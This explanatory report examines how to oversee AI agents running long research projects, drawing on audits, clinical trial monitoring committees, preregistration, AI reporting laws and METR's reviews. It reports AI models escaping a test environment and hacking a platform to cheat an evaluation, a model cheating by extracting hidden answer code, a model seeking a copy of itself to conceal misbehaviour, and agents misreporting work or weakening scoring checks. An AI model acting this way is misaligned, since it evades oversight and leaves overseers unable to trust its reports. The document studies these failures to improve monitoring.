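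People also cheated where checking was hardest. Villages reported prices accurately, since anyone could compare them with the market, but exaggerated the quantities of materials, which were buried in the road. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, and officials who expected an audit hired more of their relatives. If a company audits only the scores in its research reports, exaggeration may similarly shift to the claims about what the scores mean.

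Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms seemed to help when schools distributed them, but when neighbourhood heads did, the comments were more favourable and just as much money disappeared. A director who wants candid comments from staff should therefore not collect them through the supervising researcher.

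Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment did not test any rate between 4% and 100%.

### How a financial audit works

Financial auditing is more like checking 200 training runs, because auditors must judge a whole year's accounts from a small part of the records. They plan the audit around where errors are most likely, test records during and after the year, and then give an opinion on the accounts.

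Auditors first decide how large an error would have to be to change a reader's decision. They call an error of that size *material*. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax, so at a company with a profit of $40 million, auditors would look for errors that add up to $2 million. They use a lower figure when they test individual accounts, because small errors can accumulate. They also treat some small errors as material, such as one that turns a loss into a profit.

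A research auditor could use the same reasoning to decide where precision matters. If the director requires a gain of at least 1 point before adopting a method, an error of half a point could reverse the decision on a claimed gain of 1.2 points, but not on a claimed gain of 2.4.

Auditors can't read every invoice, so they examine a sample that the managers do not choose. They often give every dollar, rather than every invoice, the same chance of selection. Suppose a company has $100 million of invoices and the auditors examine the invoice containing every millionth dollar. This selects 100 dollars, and any invoice of $1 million or more is certain to be included. If false invoices make up 3% of the total value, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%. A research auditor could weight runs by how much of the report depends on them, so that a run behind three conclusions is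 more likely to be checked than one the report doesn't mention.

The auditors also need access to every record and employee they consider relevant. They get some evidence directly from outsiders, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance. If managers withhold something important, the auditors must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. A director should take a report that the checker could not open the logs of runs 60 to 80 just as seriously, even if every other run was in order.

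At companies listed on American stock exchanges, auditors report to an audit committee, a group of directors who are independent of management. The committee hires the auditors, approves their fee and hears from them directly about disagreements with managers and errors that managers refused to correct. The equivalent in an AI company would be a checker who reports to the director of research or the board without going through the supervising researcher.

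But the company still pays for its own audit. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, put auditors of listed companies under an outside body that can investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The Gujarat experiment suggests that audit committees solve only part of the problem, although auditors of large companies have more to lose from a scandal than a small environmental firm does.

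### A clinical trial's monitoring committee

An annual audit comes too late for a clinical trial in which a treatment might be killing people. Somebody has to review the results as they accumulate, without letting those results influence the doctors who run the trial. Many large trials use a *data monitoring committee* for this, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. The idea dates from a 1967 report on American heart research.

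The committee first agrees on a charter with the sponsor, the company or institute that organises the trial. In *Data Monitoring Committees*, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership that includes regulators, companies and universities, recommends agreeing on the charter before the first patient joins. The charter sets out the committee's responsibilities and how it will work, and typically covers how often it meets, what its reports look like and whether it can recommend stopping or changing the trial, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026). Advarra, which sells oversight services for trials, argues that sponsors have treated the charter as paperwork for too long. It expects the committee's independence to matter more under draft guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published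 in 2024.

Before each meeting, a statistician outside the team running the trial prepares two reports. The open report, which the sponsor also sees, shows, for example, how many patients have joined and how complete their records are. The closed report compares results between treatment groups, and only the committee and the statistician see it. CTTI recommends that they have access to all the data by treatment group from the beginning, and that the statistician be free to run any further analysis the committee requests.

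This secrecy protects the trial. Doctors who knew that the new drug was doing better might stop enrolling patients, because some would be assigned the old one. A sponsor who saw a disappointing result might be tempted to change the measure of success. After each meeting, the committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, usually without revealing the figures, and the sponsor decides whether to follow the recommendation.

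The charter or the trial's protocol sets stopping boundaries in advance so that a lucky early result doesn't end the trial. A widely used rule by the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming requires very strong evidence at the first look and close to the usual amount at the last. The table applies this rule to the five batches of ten runs that the supervising researcher might use to test the settings of run 143. The last column shows how often a change with no effect would differ from the baseline by at least the boundary amount, in either direction, at each look.

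| Runs so far | Average gain needed to stop | Frequency by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.44 points | 1 in 200,000 |
| 20 | 0.72 points | 1 in 800 |
| 30 | 0.48 points | 1 in 120 |
| 40 | 0.36 points | 1 in 44 |
| 50 | 0.29 points | 1 in 24 |

With this much noise, the average gain needed is 1.44 points divided by the number of batches. The total risk of a false alarm across the five looks stays at 5%. However, a method that stops the test early will usually look better than it is. If the true gain is 0.8 points, for example, the test can end after the first batch only if chance raises the average to at least 1.44.

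Committees also stop trials because of harm. In 1989 one recommended ending the use of two drugs in a trial on irregular heartbeats, because patients taking them were dying at a higher rate than those who weren't. Doctors had been prescribing such drugs because they believed they saved lives. Without a control group, the danger might never have been discovered, since patients with heart disease often die anyway.

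Support for monitoring committees comes mainly from reasoning and long experience. Trials that have one tend to be larger and better funded, so simply comparing them with other trials would not show how much the committee contributes.

### What happened when trials had to declare their measures

Researchers have better data on another form of pre-commitment, choosing in advance what to measure. Since 2000, anyone has been able to look up the main measure listed for a registered trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American register.

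*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

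The later trials also contain a hint about the cause. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main measure after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%), very close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. Every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so their comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around that time. They found little support for some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo was about the same in both periods, so the later treatments were not tested against noticeably stronger alternatives. Companies were involved in nearly all of the later trials, but that would normally lead to more positive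 results.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Routine heart care improved, so a new drug had less to add, and the institute was more involved in designing and running the later trials. The number of trials reporting fewer deaths from any cause also fell, from five to at most one. Registration explains this drop less well, because researchers have little freedom in how they count deaths, but with so few trials the drop could be chance.

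Registered trials can also have success rates above 8%. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals between 2010 and 2025, of which 10 (29%) had positive main results.

### Who reads the plan

Psychology has a stricter arrangement called a *registered report*. Reviewers assess a study's plan, and the journal decides before anyone knows the results whether to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

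Some of this difference may arise because researchers prefer the new format for ideas they doubt. But a 96% success rate is hard to believe in any field that tests uncertain ideas. Registered reports remove two distortions, because researchers can't change the hypothesis or analysis unnoticed and the journal can't reject the paper for finding nothing. A company could address the second by telling the team in advance that a well-run test will count as good work whatever the result.

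Plans that nobody reviews seem to achieve much less. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registration by itself made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete analysis plan had significantly less p-hacking. Many registrations were too vague to limit how researchers analysed their data.

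If nobody has psychic abilities, only about 5% of sound parapsychology experiments should succeed by chance. A registry at the University of Edinburgh reviews plans for confirmatory studies, which test hypotheses fixed in advance, and asks for revisions to almost every plan. Researchers can't change or withdraw a plan after testing begins. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found that 16% of the hypotheses in registered studies succeeded, compared with 46.6% in unregistered studies from the same journals.

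That 16% is still about three times what chance would produce, perhaps because registering a plan can't fix a badly designed experiment. Only 38 of the 53 registered studies had posted results, so some failures may also be missing. Wiseman and Watt call their evidence indicative because researchers chose whether to register.

The table compares how often hypotheses or main measures succeeded in these studies. The last row comes from a comparison, cited by Wiseman and Watt, of ordinary psychology registries that rarely scrutinise the plans.

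| Studies | Without a registered plan | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials, before and after 2000 | 57% | 8% |
| Psychology papers and registered reports | 96% | 44% |
| Parapsychology, with reviewed plans | 46.6% | 16% |
| Psychology, with plans on ordinary registries | about 68% | about 68% |

The last row shows no difference, which suggests that registration alone isn't enough. The pattern fits the idea that a plan works when someone examines it and the researcher can't quietly drop it. But it could also arise because researchers who submit to strict review are more careful to begin with.

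### When the report departs from the plan

Even a good plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the finished report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. All five journals endorsed rules that require authors to report every planned measure and declare any change. The team did not object to declared changes.

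The papers for 58 of the 67 trials (87%) broke the rules. Overall, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main measures and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 measures, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. Researchers call this *outcome switching*. In the example project, it would mean planning to judge a method by accuracy and then reporting speed because speed improved.

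The 87% includes small departures, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any changed a trial's conclusion. An earlier review they cite gives a better idea of the harm. A typical study in that review found that about 31% of trials had changed their main measure. Where researchers could assess the effect, the change favoured significant results about half the time.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter, and one told the team that it used its own judgement about which measures to report. A published standard can therefore reassure readers even when the responsible editors do not enforce it.

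Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, partly because plans and papers described the same measure in different words. An AI project could make this much faster by giving each planned measure a fixed label and using the same label in the results. Software could then list every measure that appears in the plan but not the report, or the reverse, and a person would need to read only that list.

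Goldacre and colleagues also added two measures to their own study after it had begun. They disclosed and explained the additions in the paper, as they had asked others to do.

### Copying these checks in an AI project

The randomised experiments most strongly support having someone outside the project choose and pay the checker, and having someone else recheck part of the work without warning. Neither experiment involved research or AI, so the size of the effect could be very different in AI-run research. But a checker who depends on a project's goodwill has much the same reason to be lenient in AI research as in textile manufacturing.

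A company could also treat a long AI project like a clinical trial. Before the first run, the director of research could appoint a statistician and two researchers from other teams, and agree with them on a charter that sets out when they meet, what they can see and which results would lead them to recommend a pause. They could meet every 20 days even if the director reviews the project only once a quarter, so a serious fault would go unnoticed for less time.

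In a particularly useful equivalent of the closed report, the company could keep back a second set of test questions, have software outside the agents' control score the runs on it, and show those scores only to the committee. If the agents saw the scores, they could use them to choose changes, and the second set would become as unreliable as the first. The committee could tell the agents to stop or continue without giving them the scores, though even that instruction would reveal a little about the results.

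Some features of trials would be harder to copy. A monitoring committee usually follows one comparison between two treatments, while agents may pursue 200 different changes and rewrite the scoring program during the project. Outside committee members would also have access to commercial secrets. Researchers from another team in the same company would avoid that problem but would be less independent, since they may want the company's next model to succeed as much as the project's own staff do.

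### Research that can't follow a fixed plan

A detailed plan for all 200 runs would defeat the project's purpose. The agents need to see what happened in run 100 before they choose run 101, and Anthropic found that making its agents follow fixed stages badly hurt their progress. An early plan may also commit everyone to a poor measure that nobody yet understands.

The Edinburgh registry handles this by asking researchers to label each study as exploratory or confirmatory. It asks for little detail about exploratory studies, which make up 45 of the 98 it lists, and closely reviews only the confirmatory ones. The agents could likewise explore freely for 150 runs and then name their five most promising changes. The company would then repeat each change ten times under a plan that nobody could alter.

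The plan for this second stage could fit on half a page. It would name the test questions, the number of repeats and the gain that counts as success. Testing five changes requires a higher threshold than testing one. If success means an average gain of at least 0.73 points over ten new runs, the chance that at least one of five worthless changes passes is about 5%. A change that truly adds 1 point would pass about 80% of the time.

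A half-point gain, the earlier estimate for run 143, would pass 23% of the time. Spending all 50 runs on a single change would let the company lower the passing threshold and detect a half-point gain 97% of the time, but only if the agents had picked the right change. The choice depends on whether the director is more worried about missing a small improvement or about spending every run on the wrong change.

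Even in the exploratory stage, the agents can commit to a budget, a main measure and a method for picking the five finalists, while remaining free to decide what to try. If they later find that the main measure is flawed, they can propose another, recording the date and the reason, before anyone looks at the hidden scores.

Exploration will also produce results that no plan anticipated. Suppose the agents notice that run 87 was no more accurate than the baseline but took half the computing time. A rule that allowed them to report only accuracy would hide a valuable discovery. They should report the time saving as an unplanned observation, and the director can then pay for ten new runs to find out whether it is real.

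## Periodic reports that AI developers now owe

Since 1 January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to report to a California state office on the dangers of models they use internally. Similar duties begin in New York and Illinois in 2027, and the European Union expects reports on the most powerful models sold there. None of the main AI laws requires developers to declare their main measure in advance, as doctors who run a registered trial must.

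These reports concern catastrophic risk, so a regulator would probably never hear about run 143. But companies assess that risk by running experiments, which agents may carry out, and officials see little beyond the companies' summaries of the results. Those summaries can leave out failures in the same ways as a quarterly research report.

### California's three-monthly summaries

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its reporting duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical,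 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, without needing the office's approval. The company therefore sets its own review interval, whereas in the example project the director sets it.

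The law refers to "any assessment" without fixing the number of assessments or the content of a summary. Instead, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework must explain which assessments and protections the company has in place before it uses a model extensively internally, and why it considers them adequate. It must also address the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. How much the state learns depends largely on what the company has promised to examine.

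Companies file the summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports of serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to review the summaries or compare them with the company's records. From 2027 Cal OES must also give legislators an anonymised annual report on incidents, but it doesn't have to report on the summaries, so outsiders may never learn whether a company filed any.

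Legislators had considered stricter rules. An Assembly committee's analysis from July 2025 shows that the draft at that time included yearly outside audits starting in 2030. By September, legislators had dropped a requirement to publish the assessments of internal use and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

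### Reports on releases and incidents

Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. It must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in a system card, the document they usually publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for instance, treats the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

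Because both the framework and the release report are public, outsiders can compare them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did so in February 2026 and accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards did not apply to this model. Nobody outside the state government can make a similar comparison for the confidential summaries.

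A company must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

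In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune reported in August that they were looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and later asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

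The companies' openness is encouraging, but a reader who depends on it learns about an escape only when the company chooses to mention it. A principal would want any escape to trigger a report, regardless of the damage that follows.

SB 53 also creates a periodic report inside each large company. The company must give employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the act. At least once a quarter, it must share these concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. Delaware's courts already expect directors to set up ways to hear about grave risks, but SB 53 is unusual in specifying something they must receive and how often. However, contractors aren't covered, and a research engineer who notices that agents are misreporting results may not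 be either.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to change it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

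The amended act requires the same frameworks and release reports as SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use assessments through separate channels. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The department can write further rules, so it could in principle ask for more detailed summaries than California does.

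Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other two states requires one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. The developer will hire the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law, which doesn't necessarily include checking its experiments. California has since passed two laws setting standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). Such standards could make audits more useful even if the developer still picks the auditor.

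The federal government has tried to stop the states but has not overridden these laws, which an executive order can't repeal. President Trump's December 2025 order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

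Congress could override these state requirements, and SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would override state laws for three years. The same draft would require the largest developers to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If it passed unchanged, regulators might lose the states' confidential summaries and gain more frequent audits. Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

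### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report when it puts a model on the European market. The report must justify releasing the model, document how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and include any reports by outside evaluators. The developer must normally involve such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions,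 and sooner if something undermines the original justification.

It also requires the developer to supply at least five random samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant evaluation, which no American state does. The AI Office can ask for more. If a model misbehaves in 3% of cases, five random samples have only a 14% chance of including an example of it. But the samples let an official see what the developer means by "safe behaviour" instead of relying on its description, and the developer can't simply pick the most flattering ones.

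The code's incident rules set shorter deadlines than California's and don't always require an injury. For example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the duties generally apply only if a model reaches the European market, so a company may not have to file a European report on a model it uses only for its own research, even though its most capable agents often work there first.

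In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, not the requirement for these reports. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

### What companies report voluntarily

Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports describe what the company's models could do, which protections are in place and how much risk Anthropic thinks remains. The public gets a redacted version, and in some circumstances outside reviewers get a fuller one. Under the 2024 version of the policy, when a model needed such assessments, the chief executive had to share them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, before the model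 was released.

These reports cover all of Anthropic, including models it uses only internally. They are therefore closer to what someone who reviews rarely needs than a system card, which appears only when a model is released. But Anthropic writes the reports itself and can change the policy that requires them.

OpenAI reports to a committee of its own board. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it receives regular reports on monitoring after release. The committee can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns, while Californian officials can only seek a penalty under SB 53. Outsiders can't see the briefings, so they can't tell whether the committee reads evaluation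 records or only slides about them.

### When the developer approves the review

METR provides the most detailed outside checks on such reports. Besides its reviews of single models, it carried out two broad risk assessments in 2026, one in February and March and the other from August to October. Developers answered a questionnaire for the first assessment, called the Frontier Risk Report, and OpenAI updated its answers when METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

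That review shows how much one reporting choice can change a result. METR estimated the length of software task that Sol completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement.

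OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It had accepted the same approval requirement for its earlier review of GPT-5.

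Nothing suggests that OpenAI abused this right, and METR's openness about the arrangement makes the review more credible. But an evaluator that needs the developer's approval is not strictly an independent check, and it may soften a conclusion beforehand to avoid a dispute. Readers would have trouble telling a favourable review from one whose worst finding had been removed.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic in October was better because METR could disclose that the company had removed evidence. SB 53 has a similar rule for the documents it requires developers to publish. A developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. An evaluator's contract could likewise let the developer remove secrets without letting it hide the removal.

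It also matters exactly what an outside reviewer has confirmed. OpenAI's system card puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR said only that it did not believe Sol reached the higher "Critical" threshold, so a summary would be wrong to say that METR confirmed OpenAI's rating.

### Who checks, and what a false statement costs

| Report | When it is due | Required content | Writer | Checker | Consequence of a false statement |
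|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Summary of any catastrophic risk assessment | Developer | None required | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| California, new model | On release | Uses, restrictions, summaries of risk assessments | Developer | None required, but the public can read it | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer | New state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
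| EU code | On release, then at least every six months for top models | Risk assessment, reasons for release, random samples | Developer | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months | Capabilities, protections, remaining risk | Developer | Outside reviewers in some cases | Possible penalty under SB 53 |
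| METR's reviews of models | By agreement | No fixed list | METR | Developer checks for secrets | Mainly loss of reputation |

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so the ban can also apply to voluntary reports. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. If the state had a one in ten chance of discovering a false statement, a $1 million penalty would deter a company only when the statement was worth less than $100,000 to it, and delaying the release of a major model by a week could easily cost more than that.

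These figures leave out damage to a company's reputation, which may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty. But both depend on someone discovering the violation.

### Summaries or access to records

Developers have good reasons to send summaries instead of full records, which could show a thief how a company protects its models or an attacker which safeguards have failed. SB 53 likewise keeps the reports out of public records because disclosure could threaten public safety. METR also considers it reasonable for developers to check outsiders' reports for sensitive details.

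Summaries also cost much less than the records themselves, both for the company and for a state office, which would need specialists to understand the records. AI methods change quickly, so a detailed list of required records might soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

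The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is harder to assess. Staff may write more frankly about a failure if they don't expect their account to be published, and a company that must disclose every problem it finds has a reason not to look for them. OpenAI shared internal incidents with METR under a confidentiality agreement, including cases where a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This suggests that confidentiality can help, though OpenAI might have shared the incidents without the agreement.

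Critics reply that a summary is hard to trust if nobody can compare it with anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". CalMatters (2025) notes that state officials may remove whatever the company calls a trade secret from incident reports before passing them to legislators. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, is more favorable to the law but concludes that California needs better ways to assess companies' claims and more information about serious incidents.

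METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour and that the company would report it. But METR argues that reviewers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a better-behaved model has only learned to avoid the monitor, and that a review before release can't show this.

The security argument is strong against publishing records but much weaker against letting an inspector read them on the company's premises, since financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts. The candour argument applies to inspectors too, because employees may write less in a log that a regulator might read. It applies less to records that software creates automatically, because nobody decides what goes into them.

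### Failed experiments stay out of the reports

Neither the state laws nor the European code requires a full count of experiments or a report on failed work. The code comes closest, since it requires detailed evaluation results and random samples from the evaluations in a report. But reviewers can't use those samples to detect evaluations that the developer left out.

Suppose agents test whether a new model can get past the company's monitor. They try 40 setups, and the model succeeds in three. The agents adjust the monitor, run ten new tests in which the model never gets past it, and write that "the model did not evade monitoring in final testing". The company puts this sentence in its summary for California. The sentence is true, but an official who knew about the three successes would ask whether the adjustment had fixed the general weakness or only those three cases.

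SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, so leaving out the three successes might break the law. But the attorney general would first have to learn about them, perhaps from an employee, because the law gives the state no routine access to the logs.

Even then, the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the agents left out the successes and no employee noticed, the company could say it had believed its own report. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the agents' summary without checking the log. A company that did check would have a better defence, but it would also be more likely to find something it had to report.

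## What a report to a rare reviewer should contain

None of the main AI laws makes a company count its failed experiments, but a director of research can require it of the company's own agents. In the example project, the agents have finished their 200 runs and the director has two hours for the quarterly review. If the agents chose the format, the first page might read:

> Accuracy is up 2.7 points. We reached 72.4% with a new setting for how quickly the model learns (run 143), compared with 69.7% for the standard method. Most of the changes we tried improved accuracy. We recommend building the new setting into the next large model and extending the project by 90 days.

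Every number on this page is accurate. But the 69.7% comes from a single run of the standard method the day before the project began, and happened to fall below the 70.0% that the company has measured many times. The director requires a gain of at least 1 point before adopting a method, so the page would probably win approval for both requests.

A better first page would have eight parts. Strong evidence supports some of them, but others rest on little more than theory or a few well-known failures.

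### The decision and earlier promises

The page should begin with the decision the director has to make, the options, and what will happen if the director doesn't reply. If the project continues by default, the agents may not have to prove anything. If it stops by default, they have a reason to supply evidence, but good work could end because the director was on holiday. As a compromise, the agents could finish the runs in progress and start no new ones. The options should include partial measures such as a two-week pause, which Crossrail's sponsors lacked. Nobody seems to have tested defaults like these on AI projects.

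Next, the page should quote each promise from the previous report, or from the original plan for a first report, with its outcome beside it. Software should copy the promises, because anyone who retypes "test on a second set of questions by week 10" can turn it into the vaguer "continue broader testing".

There is good evidence that agents' reports blur this difference. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents. Where they could, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final report. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The comparison was coarse, since it sorted everything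 into six types of action and a typical report contained only four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing people the plan, the log and the report together, but they did not test whether this helps.

### The full count and the headline result

The third part is the full count of runs, along with the lines of work the agents abandoned and the rule they used to choose their headline result. This part has the strongest support, because it follows from arithmetic. The best of 200 worthless runs beats the baseline by 2.7 points on average, the same gain as on the flattering page. The count is also easy to produce, since software can take it from the run log. Even so, only 67% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined disclosed both the number of attempts and how the system had selected its results. Readers are bad at correcting for selection, so the page should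 also give the best score expected from chance alone.

A report on 200 runs can list the lines of work, with the number of runs in each and the reason it ended. This list is short enough to read and doesn't favour the successful lines. Neither a count nor a few chosen highlights can describe that many runs. In the coding sessions, a typical agent took 59 actions, and the average report referred to about one action in eleven.

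The headline result needs a margin of error, a label showing which run produced it, and a fresh rerun by someone outside the project. The label matters because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real results from the wrong run. The statistical case for a fresh run is also strong, because its result isn't affected by the luck that got run 143 chosen. The case for using an outsider rests mainly on pollution audits in Gujarat, which are strong evidence about factories but indirect evidence about AI research. False reports of compliance there fell by about 80% under a package of changes that included independent auditors.

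An outsider can rerun the agents' code or write a new version from their description of the method. Rerunning the code shows whether the score was luck. A new version also shows whether the description is complete and whether the idea works without some accidental feature of the original code. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a procedure for auditing research agents, cites work in which an idea's ranking against others changed between independent versions. Writing a new version takes more work, so a company might do it only for a method it is about to build into a large model.

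### Failures, changes of plan and the case against

The fifth part covers failures and departures from the plan. For every claim that something did not work, it should give the size of the test and the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting integrity faults in research agents' work, lists useful checks for whoever reviews this part. They include whether unfavourable results, including those from runs that ended early, appear in the summary or headline as well as elsewhere in the report, and whether the doubts an agent expressed during the work appear in the final text.

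Small departures from the plan can be hard to spot. Suppose the agents change the scoring program so that it accepts answers close to the right one. The program still passes all its technical tests, and every score after the change is higher. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could find decisions like this that a person would want to check. Organising the evidence into a graph of related actions helped most of the eight models. But no model scored above about 0.52 out of 1 at identifying the decision in the cases taken from real sessions, where the user had later objected to something the agent did. A company can't rely on a monitor to find every departure, so the agents should record each one as they make it, and software should compare the plan with the log.

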